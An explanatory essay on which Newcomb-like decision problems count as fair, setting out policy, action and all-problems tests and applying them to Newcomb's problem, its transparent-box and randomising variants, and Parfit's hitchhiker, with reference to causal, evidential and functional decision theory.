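# Which Newcomb-like problems are fair, judged by whether payoffs depend only on behaviour

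## What the fairness tests ask

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Decision theorists often compare rival theories by imagining a follower of each in the same thought experiment and seeing who ends up richest. This comparison is informative only if the thought experiment is fair, meaning that an agent's payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it.

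Suppose a plain offer pays $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y. This offer is fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses. Now suppose an alphabetical offer pays an agent $10 for choosing X only if it chose X because X comes before Y in the alphabet. This offer is unfair because an agent who chooses X for the money gets nothing, even though it made the same choice as an agent who gets $10.

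The disputed cases are harder to sort because they involve a predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice and sets part of the payoff based on that forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Similar problems are called "Newcomb-like". The predictor usually bases her forecast on how the agent thinks, so an agent that ends up with little money can complain that she punished its way of thinking, while its critics will answer that she punished only its choice. Settling this dispute requires a test that states what may differ between two agents and what must then stay the same.

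### Agents, policies and three theories

The agent in these problems can be a person, a program, or anything else that makes observations and picks acts. Its algorithm is the procedure it uses to pick an act from an observation. Its policy maps each observation it might make in the problem, including those it never makes, to the act the algorithm would pick. For example, someone who carries an umbrella under grey skies and leaves it at home under blue ones has that whole policy even on a grey day.

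A policy may also assign probabilities to acts. Choosing X with probability 0.3 is a different policy from choosing X for certain, even when both lead to X.

Different algorithms can yield the same policy. For example, an agent that picks the first option alphabetically and an agent that picks the option worth the most money both choose X when given the plain offer.

Most of the argument about fairness concerns three theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence, such as a forecast that a predictor made yesterday. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed, so it counts any correlation between act and outcome, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky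 and Soares, 2017), recommends the output of one's decision function that would be best, taking into account every place where something computes or models that function. A predictor's accurate model of the agent is one such place. The model's output must match the agent's, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. FDT's term for this relation is subjunctive dependence.

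### Three tests

The policy test compares agents within a single problem. A problem passes if any two agents with the same policy in that problem have the same distribution of payoffs. Write $\pi_A$ for agent A's policy in the problem, and $D(A)$ for the probabilities with which A receives each possible payoff. The condition is that for all agents A and B,

$$\pi_A = \pi_B \;\Rightarrow\; D(A) = D(B).$$

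The test concerns distributions of payoffs because two agents who behave alike may still have different luck. If a coin toss decides between $5 and $15, one agent may get $5 and the other $15. This is fair as long as both had the same chances. "All agents" means every agent that could face the problem, including those that never have.

A problem passes the action test if agents that perform the same acts get the same payoff when outside chance events are held fixed. Outside chance events are those the agent doesn't affect, such as coin tosses and the weather. Only the acts agents actually perform matter for this test, not what they would have done in other circumstances.

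The all-problems policy test is a weaker form of the policy test. It compares only agents that behave alike in every problem, and requires them to have the same distribution of payoffs in the problem being tested.

Any problem that passes the policy test also passes the all-problems test. Two agents that behave alike in every problem behave alike in this one, so by the policy test they have the same distribution of payoffs here, and the all-problems test requires nothing more. The converse is false. Suppose a predictor pays $10 to whoever would behave a certain way in some other problem. Two agents can then behave alike in this problem but receive different payoffs because they would behave differently in the other. The problem therefore fails the policy test but passes the all-problems test, which compares only agents that behave alike in every problem.

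A problem can pass the action test but fail the policy test when an agent's algorithm affects which situation the agent meets. The same acts then always earn the same money, but the same policy may not. For example, suppose a doorkeeper reads each agent's source code. She sends agents that choose the alphabetically first option to a room with a red button, and all other agents to a room with a blue button. In either room the agent may press or refuse. Pressing red pays $10, pressing blue pays $1 and refusing pays nothing. An alphabetical agent presses in either room because "press" comes before "refuse", and a money-counting agent presses in either room because pressing pays more than refusing.

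| Agent | Policy | Room | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | Press in either room | Red | Press red | $10 |
| Money-counting | Press in either room | Blue | Press blue | $1 |

Everyone who presses red gets $10, everyone who presses blue gets $1 and everyone who refuses gets nothing, so the problem passes the action test. This counts pressing red and pressing blue as different acts, which seems natural when the agent can see the colour. But the two agents have the same policy and get different payoffs, so the problem fails the policy test. It also fails the all-problems test, because a program that sorts its options from Z to A and takes the last one will match the alphabetical agent in every problem, and the doorkeeper will still send it to the blue room.

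A problem can also pass the policy test but fail the action test. A predictor may reward an agent for what its policy prescribes after an observation that, by chance, the agent never makes. Two agents can then perform the same acts and receive different payoffs, even though the payoffs depend only on policy and chance.

### Where the tests come from

The complaint that Newcomb-like problems are unfair is older than the fairness tests. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, early defenders of CDT, considered the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" and replied that when a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational agents will of course be rich. Yudkowsky (2010) discussed this reply in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out timeless decision theory (TDT), the predecessor of FDT. He granted that a predictor could hate some type of agent and leave it poor whatever it chose.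 But a predictor who cares only about the choice will pay any agent that makes the right one, however the agent arrives at it, and he thought the two cases needed different names.

Yudkowsky called a problem decision-determined if all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whichever algorithm produced the decision. Past results cannot establish this, as his vaccine example shows. Nearly everyone offered a choice of two vaccines has taken vaccine A and been ill for a week, and a few have taken vaccine B and been ill for a month. So far, the same choice has always had the same result. But vaccine B causes a month's illness in people with one genotype and a day's illness in people with another, while vaccine A causes a week's illness in both. By coincidence, only people with the first genotype have tried B, so the record doesn't show that the payoff depends on genotype as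 well as choice.

Yudkowsky therefore applied the requirement to the problem's mechanism, the full recipe for computing what each agent gets. The only property of the agent that the recipe may refer to is its decision-type, meaning the sort of choice it makes in a decision it faces in the problem, past or future. The recipe may include lotteries. If a predictor fills the box with 90% probability for anyone who will take only that box, one such person may find it full and another may find it empty, but the problem is still decision-determined.

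The vaccine case also shows that a verdict can depend on what one counts as part of the agent. If genotype is a trait of the agent, two agents can share the policy "take B" and face different illnesses, so the problem fails the policy test. If genotype is an outside chance event with the same odds for every agent, and the agent observes the result before choosing, the policy is a map from genotype to vaccine. Two agents with the same map have the same distribution of illnesses, so the problem passes.

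Yudkowsky also defined a narrower class than decision-determined problems, called action-determined problems, in which the mechanism depends on no property of the agent except the acts it has already taken. He suggested that a causal decision theorist would call this class fair, and argued that no agent can outdo a CDT agent on it. Any action-determined mechanism can be rewritten as a decision-determined one, but not the reverse. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has yet to make.

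Yudkowsky's two terms differ somewhat from the tests above. Action-determination restricts the order of events, whereas the action test requires only that everyone who performs the same act get the same payoff. That can happen when a predictor never errs, so a problem can pass the action test even though the predictor moved first. Decision-determination is close to the policy test but handles randomising agents differently. Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem in 1969, specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky counts that as a dependence on the algorithm, since someone who takes only the closed box on a coin flip does worse than someone who reasoned their way to the same act. The policy test allows it, because a fifty-fifty policy is different from a policy of taking one act with certainty,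 and different policies may have different payoffs.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares gave a shorter, informal definition of fair problems as those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The clause about behaviour corresponds to the policy test. They deliberately made it stricter than the all-problems test, because they concede that one can design a problem that punishes an agent for behaving rationally in a different one, and that no theory is safe from such designs. They argue for accepting predictions as fair on the grounds that an agent might plausibly say it has no control over which decision procedure it runs, but could much less plausibly say that it has no control over what it does.

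None of the three tests has a counterpart to the clause about accurate beliefs. Suppose a liar announces that Y pays $10 when in fact X does. The payoffs still depend only on the choice, so the problem passes, but an agent who reasons well from the announcement gets nothing, and its decision theory is not to blame. Abram Demski's essay *coherent care* develops a related condition called "calibration". A problem is calibrated for an agent if the agent's expectations match what objectively happens when that agent is in it. The same problem can be calibrated for one decision procedure and not for another, and Demski thinks one can meaningfully compare two procedures on a problem that is calibrated for both.

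Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that any payoff set by a forecast is illegitimate. According to this objection, we decide in order to pick acts for their effects, so a problem in which the deciding itself has other effects is no better than one that pays people for believing the sky is green. He answers with a case from Derek Parfit. A motorist stranded in the desert promises a reward to a passing driver, who can tell whether the promise is sincere. Suppose helping costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. A selfish driver will stop only for someone who will really pay, and he has no opinion about whether that person is rational.

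That reply is better evidence that such problems matter than that they are fair, since people can face problems that are unfair by the policy test. Yudkowsky himself says the desert case is not purely decision-determined in real life, because how readily a person blushes may depend on how that person reasons, so two people who would both pay can be treated differently. He calls this "decision-contamination".

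### Attempts at a formal definition

Yudkowsky and Soares close by wishing for a simple formal criterion that separates fair problems from unfair ones, and a footnote explains one reason it is hard to find. Suppose Fiona is an FDT agent and someone punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona. Fiona always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Intuitively the game is unfair to her, but it passes the policy test because anyone who takes the copy's action loses, whatever their reasons. The footnote suggests comparing Fiona's result with a CDT agent's result in a matching game built around a copy of the CDT agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to find the matching game in general.

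The trick works against any theory that settles on a definite act, so each such theory does badly on some problem that passes the policy test. Passing means that the payoffs don't depend directly on the agent's algorithm, but the designer may still have chosen them with a particular algorithm in mind.

Several formal frameworks need no fairness test because the languages they use to describe problems have no terms for algorithms. The most familiar is the extensive-form game, a tree whose branching points are decisions or chance moves and whose branches end in payoffs. Decision points that the player cannot tell apart form one information set, and the player must follow the same rule at all of them. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, a pseudonym of Vladimir Slepnev, 2014) applied such trees to updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that evaluates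 whole policies. A prediction can be represented as an extra decision point in the same information set as the real one. No branch depends on how the player thinks, so the player's policy determines the distribution of payoffs.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* replaces the tree with a computer program that represents the world and contains the agent as a subprogram. To represent a predictor, the world-program calls the agent once to find out what it will do and again to compute the reward. Only the agent's answers to those calls affect the result. The halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a given program will ever stop, lets the agent reason about the program that contains it.

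A third version uses provability logic, a formal language for statements about what mathematics can prove. Let $\vec{a}$ be a list of sentences recording which action an agent takes, $\vec{b}$ the same for another agent, and $\vec{P}(\vec{a})$ the list of sentences recording which outcome the first agent then gets. A problem is provably extensional if the logic, known as GL, proves

$$(\vec{a} \leftrightarrow \vec{b}) \rightarrow (\vec{P}(\vec{a}) \leftrightarrow \vec{P}(\vec{b})).$$

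It is provable that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Agents in this setting make no observations and take a single action, so an agent's policy is the same as its action.

Slepnev regards the three classes as basically equivalent, and he has not found a comparable class for ordinary programs without oracles. That gap matters for cases such as Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has more computing power than its predictor. This problem fits none of the three classes.

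Demski's definition in *coherent care* is looser. A decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function may call the procedure at several decision points and use the answers, but it cannot read the procedure's source code. This definition therefore excludes the alphabetical offer from decision problems altogether, rather than classing it as an unfair one. The definition leaves open which decision points belong to one problem. If the function calls the procedure on a choice that the agent will never face, one could say that it rewards behaviour outside the problem, or that the problem is larger and includes that choice.

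In a problem with several agents, the environment can be fair while the other agents discriminate. The environment is fair if everyone's payoffs are a function of everyone's acts, because that function takes no agent's algorithm as input. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the other player cooperates only with blue-eyed agents, a brown-eyed agent does worse than a blue-eyed agent with the same policy, even though the payoffs depend only on the players' acts. One can require the other agents to respond only to how they expect an agent to act in fair problems, but then "fair agent" and "fair problem" are each defined in terms of the other, and something like a ranking of agents by complexity is needed to stop the regress. Such a rule would also let the other player respond to what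 an agent does in other fair problems, which the all-problems test permits but the policy test does not.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, supply the most general model of this kind, though for another purpose. They want to know whether a CDT agent who suspects it may be a simulation would choose the policy that it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In their model the agent has a policy $\pi_0$, a set of probabilities over acts. Parts of the environment that they call dependants, such as predictors or twins, have policies of their own, and a dependence function gives each of these from the agent's:

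$$\pi_j = F_j(\pi_0).$$

The problem starts in some state. The dependant assigned to that state draws an act from its policy, and the act and chance together determine the next state. This repeats until an end state gives the agent its utility. An exact copy of the agent has the same policy as the agent, so $F_j(\pi_0) = \pi_0$. A dependant can also be a less exact copy. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$, and the dependant is a version of the agent on medication that, with probability 0.2, makes it choose between cooperating and defecting at random. It then cooperates with probability $0.8p + 0.1$.

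Everything downstream of $\pi_0$ depends only on $\pi_0$ and chance, so every problem in this form passes the policy test. However, the model is built on the assumption that the test is meant to check. Cooper and colleagues describe the dependence as subjective, meaning that $F_j$ represents what the agent can infer about the dependant from its own policy. A predictor who reads DNA at birth could have a dependence function that is accurate for a typical person but still treat two people with the same policy differently. To find out whether one function holds for every agent, one has to look at how the predictor works.

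### How to classify a case

To apply the tests, we list each policy available in the problem with its payoff, then look for two agents that behave alike but receive different payoffs. In the table for the two offers at the start, $p$ is any probability between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Plain offer | Alphabetical offer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X | $10 | $10 for an alphabetical agent, $0 for any other |
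| Choose Y | $0 | $0 |
| Choose X with probability p | $10 with probability p | $10 with probability p or less, depending on the agent's reasons |

Under the plain offer, each policy has a single payoff, which doesn't depend on anything else about the agent. The alphabetical offer fails the test because two agents who both follow policy X can receive different payoffs.

A case fails if even one pair of agents behaves alike but gets different payoffs. Failing to find such a pair is only weak evidence for a pass, as the vaccine record shows, so each step of the mechanism must be checked to confirm that it uses nothing about the agent except its policy. In the action test, the rows are the acts that agents perform, and there is a separate table for each possible combination of outside chance outcomes. The all-problems test counts only pairs that behave alike in every problem, not just in the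 case being tested.

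## Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. She has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

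| Act | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both boxes are opaque in Nozick's original version, but making one of them clear doesn't change the structure, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Arbital's online article *Newcomb's Problem* adds that the predictor never plays with the same person twice, so nobody can gain by leaving the $1,000 behind to influence her next prediction.

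Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. But if the forecast is usually right, most one-boxers end up with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers with $1,000. Readers of *Scientific American* disagreed about which fact should settle the choice. In Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick counted 89 letters for one-boxing and 37 for two-boxing among the first 148.

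### Applying the tests

If the predictor is right about every agent that could face the problem, every agent who doesn't randomise gets $1,000,000 for one-boxing or $1,000 for two-boxing, whatever their reasons. None of them gets $0 or $1,001,000, because both payoffs require a mistaken prediction.

The problem therefore passes the action test. It also passes the policy test, because all agents make the same observations before choosing, which makes a policy just a choice of act. It therefore passes the all-problems test as well.

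Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Policy | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

At one point they print $999,000 as the average for one-boxing, but $990,000, which they give later, is correct.

In their model, the forecast has the same chance of being right whatever the agent does, as if the predictor rolled a hundred-sided die and reversed her forecast on one face. Agents with the same policy then have the same distribution of payoffs, so the problem still passes the policy test and the all-problems test. It also passes the action test, because once the roll is fixed, each act has only one payoff. These results depend on every agent having the same chance of being misread.

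### Does the predictor punish rational agents?

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, since any agent that predictably one-boxes gets the million. They would agree that she had treated a CDT agent unfairly if she scanned its brain and left the box empty because the agent followed CDT.

Two examples support the claim that payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend only on behaviour. A CDT agent that can bind itself to one-boxing before the forecast will do so, because this causes the predictor to fill the box. It will then collect the million while still following CDT. An agent that picks the first option alphabetically will choose "both boxes" over "one box" and get $1,000, although nobody thinks its method is rational.

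Gibbard and Harper argued instead for two-boxing in their 1978 paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They start from the idea that a rational agent asks, for each act, what would happen if it performed that act. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not. Two-boxing is better either way, since it brings in $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Someone who reasons like this isn't trying to outwit the predictor. As Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers, they expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

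David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), defended the same position against the taunt in his title. He argued that two-boxers did not turn down a million, because "when we made our choices, there were no millions to be had". The predictor had reserved the money for people she expected to choose irrationally. Lewis preferred to say that she "pre-rewarded" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. She responds to a disposition she detected in advance, and by the time of the choice it is too late for the chooser to acquire a different one.

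A perfect predictor makes no difference to this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist can accept that a one-boxer is then certain to get the million and still hold that the one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. The theorist can also recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, because cultivating it would be rational even though the one-boxing it leads to would be irrational.

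Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in a post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that one-boxers and two-boxers don't face the same choice. A one-boxer who got the million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who got $1,000 chose between that and nothing. He compares this to a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT endorsers will eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT.

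The dinner fails the policy test because two guests who would order the same dish from any given menu can get different meals, whereas Newcomb's problem has no such pair. The analogy does show that comparing agents' results is uninformative unless they faced the same choice, but the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including what is in the box, and by that standard two-boxers always do $1,000 better. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose defence of one-boxing Schwarz discusses, holds fixed only what the agent knows, and by that standard one-boxers do far better. Schwarz concedes that neither side can justify its standard without assuming its own theory.

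Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The charge cannot count on its own against a new theory that recommends one-boxing, because whether one-boxing is rational is the question in dispute. It would be reasonable if the problem rewarded choosing whichever option comes first alphabetically, since that method gives bad answers in most other problems.

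Lewis came close to agreeing. He asked whether one-boxers must at least accept that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that the predictor instead announces she will leave the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT, the one-boxers' own standard.

Suppose one-boxing is irrational by that standard. One-boxers will then almost certainly find the million, which makes one-boxing the better news and therefore rational. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers will find the million, and two-boxing becomes rational. If the choices are equally good, neither is irrational and she never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so the announced rule is impossible. A predictor can reward what EDT counts as irrational only by surprise, but she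 can announce a reward for what CDT counts as irrational, because the announcement doesn't change what the act causes. A one-boxer can therefore consistently reject the moral that Gibbard and Harper drew, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

Applying the policy test does not require deciding whether one-boxing is rational. A problem that rewards foolish behaviour can pass the test, as long as it rewards everyone who behaves that way. Even if one-boxing is irrational, the predictor pays everyone she expects to do it.

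### Two meanings of "depends on behaviour"

The charge of unfairness has more force if "depends on behaviour" has a causal meaning. Let $f$ be 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and let $a$ be 1 if the agent two-boxes and 0 if it one-boxes. The payoff in dollars is

$$1{,}000{,}000f + 1{,}000a.$$

When the predictor is perfect, $f = 1 - a$ for every agent, so the payoff is $1{,}000{,}000 - 999{,}000a$. It depends only on the act, in the sense that agents who act alike get the same amount. The three tests require only this covariation with behaviour, because they compare different agents.

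Causal dependence concerns a single agent at the moment of choice. Nothing the agent does then can change $f$, so switching from one-boxing to two-boxing adds $1,000 and leaves the rest of the payoff unchanged. The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's correspondents, made this distinction when he accused one-boxers of comparing the average payoffs of two groups of people instead of the payoffs open to one individual.

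Newcomb's problem is unfair if a problem is fair only when every difference between two agents' payoffs is an effect of the difference in their acts. A one-boxer ends up $999,000 ahead of a two-boxer, but the difference in their acts accounts only for the $1,000 that the one-boxer left behind. The million comes from what the predictor did earlier. This standard is close to the one that defines Yudkowsky's class of action-determined problems, which he expected causal decision theorists to call fair.

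Ordinary language doesn't settle which meaning is right. Suppose a one-boxer says, "If I had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it." *Two-boxing is irrational* reports that Gibbard and Harper consider this false even if the predictor never makes a mistake. But people do sometimes reason backwards. If someone who insists on eight hours' sleep got up at eight, it is natural to say that he would have gone to bed earlier if he had got up at six. Lewis recognised such "back-tracking" statements but did not think they should guide choice. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that the backward reading is available when the predictor is highly reliable, though he finds the ordinary reading more natural when she is less reliable.

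FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, which is stricter than covariation but doesn't require the act to cause the forecast. If two calculators in different cities happen to be pink, their colours merely covary, since painting one green would leave the other pink. Their answers to the same sum are subjunctively dependent, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the forecast and the choice are related in the same way.

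A commenter on the online essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* raised the causal meaning again in 2026. The essay counts a problem as fair only if the predictor can simulate what an agent does but has no information about its decision theory. The commenter replied that Newcomb's problem is "clearly unfair" by other reasonable definitions. The commenter argued that usefulness is a causal notion, so the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option, and specifically punishes agents who choose by causal expected utility.

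The premise is correct by CDT's standard of usefulness, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An agent that two-boxes for alphabetical reasons loses the million too. Now suppose the clear box contained an invoice for $1,000 that whoever took the box had to pay. CDT would then recommend leaving it behind, and the same predictor with the same rule would give CDT agents the million. Her rule depends only on which boxes she predicts an agent will take, and it works against CDT agents only because the clear box contains something worth having. The commenter could answer that whoever designed the problem put the $1,000 there to disadvantage CDT agents, but the policy test allows that.

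One drawback of the causal standard is that it counts any payoff set by a forecast of a later choice as unfair, even the essay's example of a job that goes only to someone the employer thinks won't slack off. It therefore can't distinguish a predictor who responds only to what agents will do from one who penalises a particular theory.

### Agents who randomise

An agent could also leave the choice to chance. *Cheating Omega* (Omega is a common name for the predictor) describes a plan to make two quantum coin flips and two-box only if both come up tails. If the predictor fills the box for anyone more likely than not to one-box, this plan guarantees the million and adds $1,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of $1,000,250.

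Nozick had already ruled this out in a footnote. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who will "consciously randomize", for example by letting the choice depend on whether the next object they see is blue. The plan with two coin flips is therefore worth only $250 on average. In the table, the predictor is always right about an agent's policy, and $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Opaque box | Payoff |
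|---|---|---|
| One-box for certain | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box for certain | Empty | $1,000 |
| One-box with probability p, otherwise two-box | Empty | $0 with probability p, $1,000 with probability 1 − p |

With this clause, the problem fails the action test. Suppose one agent is certain to one-box, while another flips a coin, gets heads, and one-boxes as a result. Both take the same action, and the coin would have landed heads for either of them, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. If the predictor could foresee how the coin would land and filled the box for everyone who would in fact one-box, both agents would get $1,000,000 and the problem would pass the test.

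The problem still passes the policy test, because policies can include probabilities and each policy in the table has a single distribution of payoffs. However, Nozick's word "consciously" can make it fail. Suppose one agent decides to flip a coin, and another is equally likely to take either option because of random noise in its brain. They have the same policy. If the predictor leaves the box empty only for the agent who flips the coin, she is responding to how that agent decides, and the problem fails the test. It passes only if she treats all agents with the same probabilities alike, whether or not they randomise on purpose.

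## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the original Newcomb's problem, a policy is just a choice of act. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the large box holds the million before deciding whether to also take the small box, which holds $1,000. Its policy must therefore specify what it would do on seeing the large box full and on seeing it empty.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, credit Gibbard and Harper with the transparent boxes. Under the usual rule, from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, the predictor fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The table lists the four policies that don't randomise. The payoffs are for a perfect predictor, and the averages are for one who is right 99% of the time.

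| If full | If empty | What happens | Payoff | Average at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Finds a full box, one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | Finds a full box, one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | Finds an empty box, one-boxes | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Finds an empty box, two-boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. An agent that two-boxes only when the large box is full finds it empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. Both agents take one box but get different payoffs, so the problem fails the action test. It passes the policy test because each policy gets the same payoff whatever algorithm produced it.

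The first verdict depends on how one describes acts. If taking a full box and taking an empty one are different acts, like pressing the red and blue buttons in the doorkeeper's rooms, then everyone who performs the same act gets the same payoff and the problem passes. But with acts described that finely, the test would pass any problem in which the agent sees the money first, even one where the predictor fills the box only for alphabetical agents.

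Unlike in the original problem, the predictor here responds to a choice that two-boxers never get to make, since anyone who would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one. Two-boxers can object to this, but the policy test allows it because a policy includes responses to observations the agent never makes.

CDT recommends taking both boxes on seeing the large one full, for the same reason as before. EDT now recommends this too, because the agent already knows what the box holds and its choice gives no further evidence about that. FDT recommends one-boxing. At 99% accuracy, followers of CDT and EDT average $11,000 and followers of FDT average $990,010.

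Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they could do so before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, since it one-boxes when it can't see the money. They consider it a flaw in a theory if its followers will pay to avoid free information. A two-boxer could still answer, as Lewis did, that there was no million to be had by the time of the choice, and with transparent boxes the agent can see that this is true.

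### Other rules for filling the box

In one version in the online post *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the predictor instead leaves the large box empty if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. MacDermott and colleagues find a third rule in earlier papers, with no condition on what the agent sees. Under this rule, she fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will in fact one-box. The table assumes that her predictions are always right where that is possible.

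| If full | If empty | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Actual-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $1,001,000 | No correct prediction |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is to one-box on seeing an empty box and two-box on seeing a full one. An agent with this policy finds the million and takes both boxes, but under the full-box rule it would get nothing. The empty-box rule passes the policy test because an agent's policy determines its payoff, but it fails the action test because two agents who both take both boxes can get different amounts, $1,001,000 and $1,000.

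No predictor can follow the actual-choice rule with an agent that one-boxes if and only if the large box is empty. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes both, so she should have left it empty. If she leaves it empty, the agent one-boxes, so she should have filled it. The agent's policy therefore has no payoff for the tests to compare. MacDermott and colleagues report that the philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with this by barring agents from following such policies.

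The actual-choice rule has the opposite trouble with an agent that one-boxes if and only if the large box is full. The predictor is right whether she fills the box or leaves it empty, so the rule doesn't determine which she does. If she fills it for some agents with this policy but not for others, depending on how they reason, the problem fails the policy test even though she has followed her rule and predicted correctly. It passes if she treats all these agents alike or fills the box with the same probability for each.

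### Predicting a policy

MacDermott and colleagues avoid both difficulties by treating an accurate prediction as one that depends on the agent's policy, not on its decision. They represent this in a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision $D$ is the decision rule $\tilde{D}$, which is the same as the agent's policy when the problem contains only one decision.

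Let $P$ be the prediction and $\tilde{P}$ its mechanism. The transparent problem then contains the chain

$$\tilde{D} \to \tilde{P} \to P \to D,$$

along with an arrow from $\tilde{D}$ directly to $D$. The agent's policy affects how the predictor predicts, and this fixes the prediction. The agent sees the prediction in the contents of the box and responds as its policy prescribes. The prediction and the decision together determine the payoff.

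The prediction cannot depend on the decision itself, because the graph would then need an arrow from $D$ to $P$ as well as the one from $P$ to $D$, and these graphs cannot contain such a loop. The prediction can depend on the policy in any way without creating a loop.

Suppose someone claims that the box is full in 99% of the cases where an agent one-boxes, and empty in 99% of the cases where it two-boxes. This claim is false of an agent that one-boxes only when the box is empty. The claim is purely statistical, so the difficulty isn't that causes would have to run backwards in time.

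A problem drawn this way passes the policy test if the policy is the only feature of the agent that affects the rest of the graph. Drawing the graph doesn't guarantee this, since the graph could also include a node for the agent's algorithm, with an arrow to the predictor.

The graph also helps to explain why the theories disagree. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for an average weighted by probability, $U$ for utility and $do$ for setting a variable from outside. CDT ranks acts by

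$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d), \text{observation}],$$

while FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, ranks policies by

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})].$$

FDT's formula doesn't take the observation as given, so changing the policy can change what is in the box. MacDermott and colleagues call this property "updatelessness", and they think it explains the one-boxing better than FDT's treatment of logical dependence does. A version of CDT that chose among policies in this way would also one-box, and a version of FDT that took the full box as given would two-box.

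### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's stranded motorist case has nearly the same structure. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent promises to pay the driver $1,000 once they reach the city, and being left to die in the desert costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy.

The lift corresponds to a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the small box behind. If the driver never errs, an agent that would pay loses $1,000 and one that would refuse loses $1,000,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each result gives $1,000,000 and $1,000. These are the payoffs in the transparent problem for agents that would one-box and two-box, respectively, on seeing a full box, provided that both would two-box on seeing an empty one.

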